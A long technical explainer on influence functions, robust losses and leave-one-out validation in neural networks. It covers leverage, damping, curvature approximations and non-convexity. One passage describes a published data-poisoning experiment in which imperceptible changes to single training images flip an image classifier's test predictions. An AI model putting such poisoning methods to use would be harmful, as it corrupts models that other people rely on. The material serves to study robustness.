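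In a linear model, the gradient with respect to a weight is the input itself, which has no limit. A ReLU unit behaves the same way while it is active and has a zero gradient otherwise. In Ghosh and Jana's ReLU network with 50 inputs from −10 to 20, a new input at 200 has a leverage of about 1.5 on the prediction at 20, and one at 2,000 has a leverage of about 15.5. A new input far to the left has a leverage of 1/15 on predictions in the flat part, however far away it is.

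Their sigmoid network does have bounded gradients. Its gradient is

(1.5φ′(1 + x), 1.5xφ′(1 + x), 1, φ(1 + x)),

where φ is the sigmoid function. The second entry contains x, but φ′ falls exponentially and outweighs it. A new input at 1,000 therefore has practically the same gradient as one at 20, and its leverage on the right plateau is only about 0.035.

With two or more inputs, the gradients are no longer bounded in a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid or tanh units, trainable input weights and non-zero output weights. Each hidden unit depends on its inputs only through one weighted sum, so there is always a direction in which the inputs grow while the sum stays fixed. For example, the unit tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) with weights 1 and −1 has a weighted sum of zero at the input (1000, 1000). The slope of tanh there is 1, so the gradient with respect to the weights is (1000, 1000), and it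 grows without limit as the input moves further along the same diagonal.

Restricting the inputs is more dependable, because a smooth network with fixed weights has bounded gradients on any bounded set of inputs. The 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, scaled to between 0 and 1, form a vector of Euclidean length at most 28. Floor area has no such natural limit, so the analyst has to impose one, for example by replacing all values above 500 with 500.

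### Kernel methods as a convex comparison

Kernel methods offer similar flexibility, and their training problem is convex. They map each input x to a vector Φ(x), often of infinite dimension, and predict with a linear function f of that vector. The kernel k(x, x′) is the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′). Koh and Liang list Christmann and Steinwart (2004) among the few earlier applications of influence functions in machine learning, which include work on the robustness of kernel methods.

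A general bound follows from the formula for anything that minimises an average loss. Suppose training minimises a convex loss plus a penalty λ‖f‖², the slope of the loss never exceeds c in size, and k(x, x) is at most 1. The gradient at the contaminating point then has length at most c, and so does the average gradient of the clean losses. The penalty gives a curvature of at least 2λ in every direction. The influence on any prediction is therefore at most

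(c + c)/(2λ) = c/λ,

wherever the corrupted input and response lie. For Huber's loss with c = 1.345, noise of standard deviation 1 and λ = 0.1, the bound is about 13.

The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), is bounded because k(x, x) is always 1. The linear kernel, x · x′, is unbounded, so an observation can have unlimited leverage, as in ordinary regression. For a neural network, the corresponding quantity is the neural tangent kernel, whose value at (x, x) is ‖g(x)‖², so the kernel is bounded exactly when the gradients are. The kernel method has two further advantages: its kernel stays fixed during training, and its penalised problem has a unique minimum.

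### Unusual inputs with correct labels

For classifiers, Jana and Ghosh derive an influence function for corrupted inputs. They leave the label probabilities at each input unchanged and contaminate only the distribution of the inputs:

G_X,ε = (1 − ε)G_X + εΔ_x*.

A share ε of the inputs now lies at x*, and their labels follow the true probabilities p*(x*). The resulting influence on the weights is

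−Ψ⁺ψ(x*) + ν.

Here Ψ is the curvature matrix up to a constant factor, and ν is any direction that Ψ leaves undetermined. The vector ψ(x*) is the gradient of the divergence at the new input, up to the same factor:

ψ(x*) = Σⱼ (pⱼ^β − (pⱼ*)^A · pⱼ^(B−1)) ∇pⱼ.

If the network can represent the true probabilities, then pⱼ = pⱼ*. Since A + B = 1 + β, every bracket is zero, and so is the part of the influence that depends on x*. That part vanishes because a strange photograph with a correct label is consistent with a model that is already right everywhere. The theorem therefore measures how a change in the mix of inputs affects an imperfect model, but doesn't cover a strange photograph with a wrong label.

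The theorem also differentiates the divergence itself. Apart from a term that does not involve the weights, the divergence matches the average training loss only in the cases noted earlier (λ = 0 or β = 1, where A = 1). The paper instead gives β = 0 and λ = −1 as the only case where they match, but this setting is outside its permitted range.

If A is not 1, a correctly labelled new input can have some influence even on a network that could represent the true probabilities. With β = 0.1 and λ = −0.5, training on individual labels turns true log-odds of 1 into 1.73 and true log-odds of 2.20 into 3.91. These are 1.73 and 1.78 times the true values, so no single weight in a linear score can reproduce both exactly. The fitted weight is a compromise between them, and adding more inputs at either point shifts it slightly.

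### A linear score, a ReLU layer and a tanh layer

Jana and Ghosh illustrate the theorem with one normally distributed input, two classes and true log-odds of

sin(x) + e^x + x^(5/3).

The models compared are a linear score, a network with one hidden layer of two ReLU units, and a network with one hidden layer of two tanh units. None of them can match the true log-odds exactly, so the influence is not zero. The gradient of the score is bounded for the tanh network but grows linearly for the other two models. In the plots, the influence on the weights stays well controlled for suitable values of β and λ.

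However, the influence can stay bounded despite this linear growth, because the formula contains the gradient of the probability, which is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the score. For their plots, Jana and Ghosh set every weight to 1, so the linear score is 1 + x. As x moves far from zero in either direction, p(1 − p) falls exponentially, and ψ(x*) falls to zero for every permitted β and λ.

At the same weights, the tanh network's score levels off at 3 on the right and −1 on the left, giving probabilities of 0.95 and 0.27, while the true probabilities approach 1 and 0. Because this misfit never disappears, ψ(x*) approaches a non-zero constant on each side. A sufficiently distant input therefore influences the tanh network more than the linear score, even though only the tanh network has bounded score gradients.

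The plots also show only how the formula behaves at one chosen set of weights, not how three trained networks respond. An influence function describes a change from the weights that minimise the loss, but the example doesn't show that setting all the weights to 1 minimises it. Since none of the models is correct, different values of β and λ would normally lead to different weights.

Jana and Ghosh also trained classifiers on handwritten digits after an attack had altered every training image. For one strong iterative attack, accuracy on clean test digits was 65.2 per cent with cross-entropy and 65.8 per cent with the best S-divergence setting. This small difference is weak evidence of robustness, since the S-divergence figure is the best of many settings. We can also infer little from it about the effect of a single corrupted observation, because the attack altered the whole training set.

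### Unusual inputs with wrong labels

In the earlier logistic regression, with inputs 1 and 5 and a true weight of 1, suppose an added observation has both the wrong input and the wrong label. It is recorded at x* = 20 with the label of the second class, although the first class is almost certain there. Under cross-entropy, its influence on the predicted probability at x = 1 is −10.8, compared with −2.69 on the same scale for a wrong label at x = 5. At x* = 40 the influence is −21.7, and its magnitude keeps growing in proportion to x*. Under the β-loss with β = 0.5, the influence at x* = 20 is only about −0.001, because the model gives the recorded label a tiny probability.

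Sasaki and Takenouchi (2021), in *Representation learning for maximization of MI, nonlinear ICA and nonlinear subspaces*, reach a similar conclusion for networks whose gradients grow without limit. They train a network to distinguish genuine pairs of data, such as the picture and sound from one video, from randomly matched pairs. With a loss based on the γ-divergence, the influence of an outlying pair is bounded if

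[S(1 − S)]^(γ/(1+γ)) · ‖g‖

is bounded, where S = 1/(1 + e^((1+γ)r)), r is the network's score and g is its gradient. The first factor falls exponentially as the score becomes large in either direction, so it can outweigh a growing gradient. Ordinary cross-entropy corresponds to γ = 0, where this factor equals 1 and gives no protection.

Sasaki and Takenouchi assume that the score's absolute value grows without limit as the data move away in any direction, which they regard as normal for networks with unbounded activations. This is a strong assumption when there are two or more inputs. If a continuous score is positive far away in one direction and negative far away in another, it must cross zero between them at every large distance. The score x₁ − x₂, for example, is zero along the diagonal. At (1000, 1000) the fitted probability is ½, so neither label looks unlikely and the β-loss and γ-loss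 don't reduce the observation's weight much. But if the score is written as θ₁x₁ − θ₂x₂, its gradient with respect to θ is (1000, −1000) at that point, and it grows without limit along the diagonal. Robust classification losses therefore protect against distant inputs that the model classifies confidently, but not against distant inputs near the decision boundary.

### One changed training image

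The corrupted inputs above were far from the others, but a corrupted input that looks almost unchanged can also have a large influence. Koh and Liang demonstrated this with an image classifier that distinguished dogs from fish. They took Inception v3, an image-recognition network with pre-trained weights, and trained only its top layer on 900 images of dogs and 900 of fish. The classifier correctly labeled 591 of 600 test images.

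For each of these 591 test images separately, they used influence functions to look for a small change to one training image that would make the retrained classifier misclassify that test image. The training label stayed the same, and the change was too small to alter the image's stored pixel values after rounding. They succeeded for 335 test images, or 57 per cent. Changing two training images raised the share to 77 per cent, and changing ten was enough for all but one of the 591.

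Leverage explains much of this. The changes were less than 1 per cent of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class when measured in pixels, but about as large as the corresponding distance when measured in the features that the top layer receives. The frozen layers therefore turned a tiny change in the image into a large change in the inputs of the trained layer. The changes also tended to point in directions in which the other training images varied little, so those images only weakly constrained the trained layer there. Koh and Liang expect such changes to be harder to find with more training data.

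The residual also mattered. Ambiguous or mislabelled images were good candidates for corruption, because the classifier gave their labels a low probability and their gradients were large. The classifier's confidence was lowest for a training image that contained both a dog and a fish, at 77 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the next lowest. A single change to that image altered the predictions for 16 of 30 test photographs of the same dog.

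Each change was chosen to alter a particular prediction, so these counts don't give the probability that an accidental error would alter one. Training only the top layer made the problem equivalent to logistic regression, which is convex, so the altered predictions did not come from training ending at a different local minimum. If all the layers had been trainable, the changed image could also have altered the features.

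## How is the influence of one observation estimated in practice, and does retraining confirm it?

In practice, researchers use the sample version of the influence function, mostly in the form that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks. It is the earlier formula for the weights, evaluated at the trained weights θ̂ with the curvature matrix H of the average training loss:

I(z) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂).

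Adding a small weight ε to the loss of z changes the weights by about ε · I(z). Each of the n training observations already has weight 1/n, so removing one means setting ε = −1/n, and replacing z with z′ means moving a weight of 1/n from one to the other:

change on removing z ≈ −(1/n) · I(z) = (1/n) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂),

change on replacing z with z′ ≈ (1/n) · [I(z′) − I(z)].

Multiplying either result by the output gradient g(x) gives the change in the prediction at x.

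Koh and Liang print the replacement formula with −1/n in front, but that sign contradicts their own definition. For example, a line through the origin fitted to inputs 1, 2 and 3 with responses 2, 4 and 16 has a slope of 4.14. Correcting the 16 to 6 should lower the slope to 2, and the formula above predicts exactly that change, −2.14. With the printed sign, the formula would predict a rise to 6.29.

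The formula is less accurate for removal in this example. It predicts that dropping the corrupted observation lowers the slope by 0.77, but the slope actually falls by 2.14. The formula underestimates the change because it doesn't account for the curvature that is lost with the observation. This error can also be seen as the masking described earlier, since the observation has pulled the fit towards itself and shrunk its own residual.

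Most validation studies record the loss at a test point instead of the prediction. To first order, removing z changes that loss by

(1/n) · ∇ℓ(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂),

and a positive value means that z was helping. For half the squared error, this is the change in the prediction multiplied by minus the test point's own residual. If the network already predicts the test response perfectly, the loss there doesn't change to first order, however far the prediction moves.

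### Solving for the influence without forming the curvature matrix

A network with p weights has a curvature matrix H with p² entries. For ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier with 25.5 million weights, that is about 650 trillion entries. But the influence formula uses only the vector s = H⁻¹v, where v is a gradient, and one can compute s without constructing H.

The main tool is the Hessian-vector product. For any vector v, Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v. Automatic differentiation computes it exactly in about the time an ordinary gradient takes. To get from products with H to a product with its inverse, Koh and Liang minimise

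½ sᵀHs − vᵀs.

The gradient of this expression is Hs − v, which is zero at s = H⁻¹v. The conjugate gradient method finds the minimum iteratively, using one Hessian-vector product per step. In exact arithmetic it needs at most p steps, and far fewer often give a good approximation.

Each of these products requires a pass through all the training data, which is slow for large data sets. Koh and Liang therefore also use a stochastic method based on the series

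H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …

With a single weight and a curvature of 0.1, the series is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10, the inverse of 0.1. The method builds up the sum recursively and estimates H at each step from one randomly chosen observation. The series converges only if all curvatures lie between 0 and 2, so the loss may need to be scaled down first. It also converges slowly in flat directions. For a curvature of 0.0001, the sum after 5,000 terms is about 3,900 instead of 10,000.

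Solving for s once gives many influence estimates. If v is the gradient at a corrupted observation, the inner products of s with the output gradients give that observation's influence on every prediction. If v is the gradient at a test point, the inner products of s with the training gradients rank all the training observations by their influence on that point.

### Damping

Both methods fail if the loss curves downwards in some direction. The expression ½ sᵀHs − vᵀs then has no minimum, and the series diverges. This happens often, because training usually stops before it reaches a minimum. The standard remedy is damping, which replaces H with H + λI for some small positive λ.

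Damping of strength λ multiplies the estimated movement of the weights in a direction with curvature c by c/(c + λ). With λ = 0.01, the estimate keeps 99 per cent of the movement where the curvature is 1, half where it is 0.01, and 1 per cent where it is 0.0001. Damping therefore shrinks the estimate most in low-curvature directions, where one observation can move the weights furthest.

Unlike the original formula, the damped formula gives the response of a training problem with an added penalty, (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖², that pulls the weights back towards their trained values. Retraining without an observation has no such penalty. *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* (Bae and colleagues, 2022) examined this mismatch. According to the summary of its result in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026), practical influence calculations can track a penalised response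 of this kind and remain meaningful even where they disagree with leave-one-out retraining.

Damping can also produce an influence estimate where no derivative exists. In the earlier network θ₁ max(0, x) + θ₂ max(0, x − 5), the training inputs 1, 2 and 3 don't constrain θ₂. For a new observation at x = 6 with a residual of 1, the damped influence on θ₂ is 1/λ, so the choice of λ rather than the data determines whether the estimate is 100 (λ = 0.01) or 1,000 (λ = 0.001).

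For comparing losses, the most important side effect of damping is that a fixed λ makes the influence depend on the scale of the loss. Without damping, as noted earlier, multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't change the influence. Suppose a direction has curvature 0.01 under squared error and 0.0035 under the β-loss with β = 1, in the form used earlier. With λ = 0.01, damping removes 50 per cent of the movement under squared error but 74 per cent under the β-loss, so the β-loss looks more robust than it is. A fair comparison would scale λ to the curvature of each loss.

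### Gauss–Newton and Kronecker-factored approximations

Another way to avoid negative curvature is to leave out the part of H that causes it. For a regression loss ρ with residual r, each observation contributes

ρ″(r) · ggᵀ − ρ′(r) · ∇²μ

to the curvature, where g is the gradient of the network's output and ∇²μ is the matrix of its second derivatives. The Gauss–Newton approximation keeps only the ggᵀ term. For half the squared error, this leaves A/n, the matrix from the population formula. The part that it drops is proportional to the residual, so a gross outlier in the training set can make the approximation noticeably worse.

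If ρ is convex, ρ″ is never negative, so the Gauss–Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues. With a redescending loss, both ρ″ and the eigenvalues can be negative. For the β-loss with β = 0.5, ρ″ is negative for any residual beyond 1.4 standard deviations. Replacing ρ″(r) with its average over clean noise, as the population formula does, avoids this problem.

The Gauss–Newton matrix is still p × p. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) shrinks it by treating each layer separately. In a fully connected layer, the loss gradient for the weights is the outer product of the layer's inputs a and the derivatives d of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. K-FAC treats a and d as independent, so the layer's curvature becomes a Kronecker product of two small matrices, the averages of aaᵀ and ddᵀ. For 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has a trillion entries, while the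 two factors have a million each. Inverting the factors is enough to invert the block. A refinement called EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of this product but re-estimates the eigenvalues from the data.

### Tests on handwritten digits

The standard check is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing one observation, training again and comparing the actual change with the predicted one. Koh and Liang started with logistic regression, where the loss is convex and retraining can't end at a different minimum. Their model had 7,840 weights and was trained on 55,000 images from the MNIST data set to classify handwritten digits. They picked a misclassified test image and removed, one at a time, the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on its loss. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. The stochastic method also worked well with ten repeats of 5,000 steps, a total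 of 50,000, which is fewer than the number of training images.

They then trained a convolutional network with 2,616 weights on a tenth of the data. After 500,000 steps it had not converged and H had negative eigenvalues, so they used damping with λ = 0.01. For each of the 100 most influential images, they removed that image alone and continued training from the fitted weights for 30,000 steps. The Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

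A third experiment is relevant to losses with kinks, such as absolute error. Koh and Liang trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier that minimises the hinge loss max(0, 1 − s), which has no curvature on either side of its kink. The influence formula badly overestimated the effect of removing observations. When they kept the trained weights but computed influence with a smooth approximation to the hinge, the correlation rose to 0.95. This result supports the smoothing that Ghosh and Jana use for ReLU networks, although a support vector machine is convex and much simpler.

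All of these tests used the points with the largest estimated influence. The effects of such points vary widely, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. The high correlation for the convolutional network is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how accurate the estimates are for ordinary observations.

### Depth, width, weight decay and the choice of test point

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested a much wider range of networks. They began with the Iris data, 150 flowers of three species with four measurements each, because a network for this task is small enough that H can be computed exactly. After 60,000 steps of training, they removed observations from the most influential sixth of the training set, continued training from the fitted weights for 7,500 steps and recorded the loss on the worst-predicted test flower.

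For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation, which compares only the ranking of the effects, was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of the weights) and 0.51 without it. In other experiments on the same data, widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and a depth of eight layers also lowered it considerably. Using the stochastic method instead of the exact inverse made little difference, so most of the error can't come from the approximate solver.

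They then tested larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. For each network they chose the test image with the highest loss and one with the median loss. They removed the 40 most influential training images one at a time and continued training for 6 per cent of the original number of steps. The table shows some of their Spearman correlations, with generally deeper networks further down.

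| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
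| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The small network clearly does better than the deep ones on MNIST, but smaller differences in the table mean little. With only 40 points, a correlation of 0.22 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.5, even ignoring the noise in retraining. Weight decay doesn't always help, since two of the deeper networks did better without it on CIFAR-10.

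The correlation depends on the test point in nearly every row. For the small convolutional network, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, all with high losses. Where the test loss is low, the correlation may be weak partly because cross-entropy has a small slope there, so removing an observation changes the loss very little and other errors dominate. The correlation also depends on which training points are removed. When Basu and colleagues removed images from around the 30th percentile of estimated influence instead of the top, the correlations fell sharply.

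### Disputed evidence on network size

The Iris results were not tested for statistical significance, so the apparent effects of depth and width could partly be due to chance in a few training runs. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the experiment 50 times with different starting weights and found no significant effect of depth or width. They also ran experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ten repeats and, like Basu and colleagues, found that the estimates were poor for larger networks.

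However, their Iris experiment wasn't an exact repeat, because they retrained only the last layer after removing an observation and computed influence only for that layer's weights. As in the dog-and-fish experiment, this makes the problem convex, however deep the network below that layer is. The result therefore doesn't rule out that depth makes the estimates worse when all the weights can change.

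Epifano and colleagues also questioned how researchers measure success. They show two cases with a Spearman correlation of about 0.85. On Iris, the predicted and actual changes agree except in scale, while on MNIST they differ substantially. Pearson correlation also ignores scale, since multiplying every prediction by ten leaves it unchanged. A claim about gross-error sensitivity concerns the size of a corrupted observation's effect, so testing it requires checking that the actual changes are about equal to the predicted ones, not just correlated with them.

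Epifano and colleagues also object to continuing from the fitted weights instead of retraining from scratch. After they removed an observation, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but fluctuated on MNIST, which suggested to them that the MNIST network was leaving its original minimum. Basu and colleagues had compared the two procedures and found similar weights and correlations, but neither paper establishes when continuing from the fitted weights can reliably replace retraining for large networks.

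### A new random seed can matter more than one observation

When a network is trained from scratch, the starting weights and the order of the data are random, so two runs on identical data give different networks. Their predictions may differ by more than the effect of removing one observation from a large data set. Even continued training can cause larger changes than a removal. Basu and colleagues trained a finished network for two more passes through all of ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, and the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 while the loss on another rose by 0.066. Their leave-one-out experiment used the same amount of extra training, and its correlations with the influence estimates were below 0.15.

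Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that such low correlations do not show that influence functions fail. They treat training as a random draw from a distribution of networks, and define an observation's effect as the change in that distribution when the observation is removed. On this view, comparing one run with the observation to one without it mostly measures noise, so one needs many runs of each kind. They report that common attribution methods can then approximate the leave-one-out distribution well.

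A short calculation shows how many runs this can take. Let s be the standard deviation of a prediction across seeds, d the average effect of the observation, and r the correlation between runs with and without it that share a seed. After R pairs of runs, the standard error of the estimated effect is

s · √(2(1 − r)/R).

For this to be half of d, R must be 8(1 − r)(s/d)². If the effect d is a tenth of the seed-to-seed variation s, R is 800 pairs with independent seeds, or 80 pairs if sharing a seed gives a correlation r of 0.9.

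Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured the noise directly. They trained networks on hundreds of random halves of a data set, with 20 or 40 seeds for each half, and divided the variance between seeds by the variance between halves. The median ratio was 3.43 for an image classifier trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. It was 0.19 and 0.39 for two language models, BERT and GPT-2, which started from pre-trained weights. If λ now stands for this ratio and R for the number of seeds per subset, noise lowers the measured correlation from its true value to

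true correlation / √(1 + λ/R).

For the image classifier, even a perfect prediction method would reach a correlation of only 0.48 using one seed per subset and 0.77 using five.

These figures are for removing half the data, and removing a single observation has a much smaller effect. If the effects of individual observations add up, the variance between random single removals is 4/n times the variance between random halves. The noise ratio rises to about 43,000 for the image classifier (50,000 training images) and about 450 for GPT-2 (4,656 passages of text). With one independently seeded run per removal, even a perfect method would show correlations of only 0.005 and 0.05. The additivity assumption is crude, and sharing seeds between runs would reduce the noise, but the calculation shows why a near-zero correlation can be uninformative. Koh and Liang could obtain 0.86 from single runs partly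 because they continued training from the fitted weights, which removes the variation from random starts, and partly because they chose the most influential images.

Noise does not explain every poor result, though. On the GPT-2 task, Vary and colleagues obtained a correlation of 0.46 between EK-FAC predictions and retraining, averaged over five seeds. Their formula implies that removing the remaining noise would raise it only to about 0.48. Most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation must have other causes, such as the approximation of the curvature or the size of the change, since half the data is far from an infinitesimal share.

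Influence estimates also depend on the training run. *f-INE* (2025) found that reshuffling the training data alone changed the scores from influence functions and two other attribution methods. Averaging the estimates over several trained networks reduces this variation.

Averaging over training runs can also hide an effect. In a small regression example, Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed an observation and found that the average prediction shifted only modestly, but predictions varied much more from run to run. Including a corrupted observation could have the same effect. Someone who trains and uses a single network would then face a larger risk than the average effect suggests.

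### Recent tests on language models and in reinforcement learning

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions on GPT-2-style language models trained from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on all the text and another without the sentences that contained a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact. For test sentences that only the first model handled correctly, they checked whether the training sentences with the highest influence scores contained the property.

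On average, the top-ranked sentences contained the relevant construction or fact more often than other sentences did, but success varied widely. With the best method for each property, up to 86 per cent of the top ten sentences contained the right construction for phrases such as "there are few cars". For reflexive pronouns, as in "the boy hurt himself", the figure was 30 per cent, while an ordinary keyword search reached 100 per cent. For facts, the figure was at most 35 per cent. K-FAC was the most consistent of the three approximations compared.

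The experiment tests whether the retrieved examples are relevant, not how much any one of them changes a prediction. The retraining removed whole groups of sentences and used a single seed. The scores also can't measure the size of an example's influence, because Sindlinger and colleagues scale every gradient to length one. In a regression network with one output, this would remove the effect of the residual's size. Responses 3 and 1,000 standard deviations above the fit would receive the same score under either squared-error or Huber loss.

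Two other recent papers do remove single observations. *RL-IF* (2026) used 256 retraining runs to estimate the effects in a small reinforcement-learning task, where the removal also changes the data the system later collects. The best of three attribution methods had an average correlation of 0.69 with these estimates. *LoRIF* (2026) has a design better suited to measuring small effects. It used GPT-2 small with 1,024 training sequences and removed 50 randomly chosen sequences one at a time. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models with one sequence missing, for a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed shared starting weights and data order, and all runs were done without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

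### Testing a comparison of losses

A similar design could test whether a robust loss limits the effect of one corrupted observation. One would corrupt the same response by the same amount under each loss, train with and without the corruption using shared seeds, and record the change in predictions at fixed inputs. Changes in test loss would not be comparable, because different losses have different units. Each loss would also need its own uncorrupted baseline, since the losses can lead to different networks even on clean data.

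The experiment should test several error sizes, because the losses differ mainly in how an observation's influence changes with its distance from the fit. Four losses, five error sizes and 50 seeds require 1,000 corrupted runs and 200 clean ones, fewer than *LoRIF* used.

Noise would be less of a problem than in ordinary leave-one-out tests, because the experimenter can choose an error large enough to have a visible effect. In Ghosh and Jana's S-shaped network, moving the response at the second input to 10 standard deviations from the fit should shift the left plateau by about 1.1 standard deviations of the noise under squared error, and by about 0.009 under the β-loss with β = 0.1. Fifty seeds should be enough to distinguish the two shifts, though they may not be enough to measure the smaller one precisely.

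None of the studies discussed here has run this test. The leave-one-out experiments remove existing observations and don't compare the same observation under different losses. Ghosh and Jana compare losses, but they measure prediction error across whole data sets.

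## Why does the analysis weaken for non-convex models?

The general formula, −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ), gives the rate at which a minimum of the average loss moves when the data change slightly. It assumes there is one minimum, the loss curves upwards in every direction there, and training has reached it. Logistic regression with a penalty on the weights meets all three conditions because its loss is strongly convex, meaning its curvature stays above a positive constant everywhere. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in the weights, and any of the three conditions can fail.

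### A small tilt between two minima

A single weight is enough to show what happens when there are several minima. Take the average loss

(θ² − 1)² + aθ,

where a depends on the data. At a = 0 the loss has two equally low minima, at θ = 1 and θ = −1. A negative a makes the minimum near 1 the lower one, and a positive a favours the one near −1.

The curvature is 12θ² − 4, or 8 at θ = 1, so the formula predicts that θ changes by −1/8 per unit of a. If a rises from −0.01 to 0.01, the predicted shift is −0.0025. The minimum near θ = 1 moves by this amount, from about 1.00125 to 0.99875. But the global minimum, the lowest point of the whole curve, jumps from about 1 to about −1.

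One corrupted observation can cause this jump. Suppose the clean data give a = −0.01 and the corrupted observation has the loss (θ² − 1)² + θ. If that observation makes up a share ε of the data, then a = −0.01 + 1.01ε, which turns positive just below ε = 1 per cent. The observation's influence on θ is only about −0.13, so at a share of 1 per cent the formula predicts a shift of −0.0013, while the global minimum moves by about −2. Bounded influence does not limit the jump, because its size depends on the distance between the minima.

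### The global minimum and the minimum that training finds

Ghosh and Jana's theorems are about the functional T(G), the global minimiser of the population loss, whereas training only moves downhill from its starting weights. In the example, a local maximum near θ = a/4 separates the two minima. It lies at −0.0025 when a = −0.01 and at 0.0025 when a = 0.01. Gradient descent with small steps from θ = 0.5 therefore ends near 1 in both cases, and the formula gives the correct change in this endpoint even though the global minimum has jumped.

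Only starting values between −0.0025 and 0.0025 lead to different minima before and after the change. If the starting value comes from a standard normal distribution, this happens in about 0.2 per cent of runs. Each of those runs ends about 2 lower, which reduces the average result by 0.0040, while the small shift in all the other runs reduces it by 0.0025. The influence function therefore misses the larger part of the average effect, even though it is accurate for 99.8 per cent of runs.

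Jumps between minima are a problem when the minima have nearly the same loss but make different predictions. Some jumps are harmless because they leave the function unchanged. If the network's prediction is θ²x, for example, the weights 1 and −1 give the same function and so have the same loss on any data set. Swapping hidden units doesn't change the predictions either.

### Flat directions and the path of training

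When the loss has flat directions, the curvature matrix has no inverse. An observation's influence on the weights is then ambiguous, though its influence on the predictions often is not. Flat directions also make the result of training depend on the initial weights.

Suppose a model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ and trains on two observations. Observation A has inputs (1, 0) and response 1. Observation B has inputs (1, 1) and should have response 1, but someone recorded 3. Starting from weights (0, 0), gradient descent on squared error converges to (1, 2), which fits both observations exactly.

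If we remove B and train again from (0, 0), the weights become (1, 0), and the prediction at inputs (0, 1) falls from 2 to 0. If we continue from (1, 2) instead, the weights don't change, because they already fit A, and the prediction stays at 2. The influence formula also estimates no change from removing B, because B's residual is zero and so is its gradient. But if we keep B and correct its response to 1, the data still determine both weights, and the formula correctly predicts a change of −2.

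This model is linear, and its loss is convex but not strongly convex once B is removed. A network that has memorised a corrupted response can have the same problem, so continued training without that response may not undo its effect.

### Negative curvature and unfinished training

Negative curvature can give the formula the wrong sign. If training on the two-minimum loss stops at θ = 0.5, the curvature there is −1, and the formula predicts that θ rises by 1 per unit of a, but increasing a actually makes gradient descent push θ lower. Damping corrects the sign only if λ is greater than 1. With λ = 0.01, the formula still predicts a rise, of 1.01 per unit of a.

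Stopping training early can make the formula unreliable even where the curvature is positive. The derivation drops the average gradient of the clean data because it is zero at a minimum, but training may stop before reaching one. Suppose it stops at θ = 0.9 with a = −0.01. If we change a to 0.01 and continue training, θ rises to 0.99875. Continuing with the original a would have taken θ to 1.00125, so the change in the data lowered the result by 0.0025. Comparing only the stopped network with the final one would instead show a rise of about 0.099, which comes from the extra training.

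### Redescending losses are never convex

A redescending loss can't be convex, even in a linear model, because its slope rises and then falls back towards zero, while the slope of a convex function never decreases. Tukey's loss, the log-square loss and the β-loss therefore add to any non-convexity the network already has. In classification, generalised cross-entropy and absolute error aren't convex in the network's scores either, because they are bounded above, and a convex function on the whole line is bounded above only if it is constant.

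Suppose a model predicts the same number θ for every input, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the data consist of 90 responses of 0 and ten corrupted responses of 10. Squared error has one minimum, at 1. The β-loss with β = 0.5 has its global minimum almost exactly at 0 and a local minimum almost exactly at 10. The corrupted responses have practically no influence at the minimum near 0, and the correct responses have practically none at the one near 10. The influence function is tiny in both places, so we can't use it to tell which minimum training has reached.

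Training may also fail to get started. From θ = 20, the nearest responses are 10 standard deviations away, and each pulls on θ with a force of about 10⁻¹⁰. A large initial σ helps, since with σ = 10 the same responses are only one or two standard deviations away. Setting the initial σ from the untrained network's residuals, as Ghosh and Jana do, therefore helps optimisation, although σ has to shrink later for the loss to resist outliers.

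### Splitting the gap between influence estimates and retraining

Retraining experiments often found low correlations with influence estimates in deep networks. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the disagreement by going from retraining to the influence estimate in five steps, changing one thing at a time:

1. Continue from the trained weights instead of starting again from the original ones (warm-start gap).
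2. Add the penalty on distance from the trained weights that damping implies (proximity gap).
3. Replace the training loss with one that the trained weights already minimise, even if training stopped early (non-convergence gap).
4. Replace the network with its linear approximation and the loss with a quadratic one (linearisation error).
5. Solve the resulting equations approximately (solver error).

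They removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and measured each step by the average distance between the two networks' outputs on the training set. The table gives some of the results. The multilayer perceptrons are fully connected networks with two hidden layers. Concrete is a regression data set on concrete strength, and FashionMNIST contains small images of clothing.

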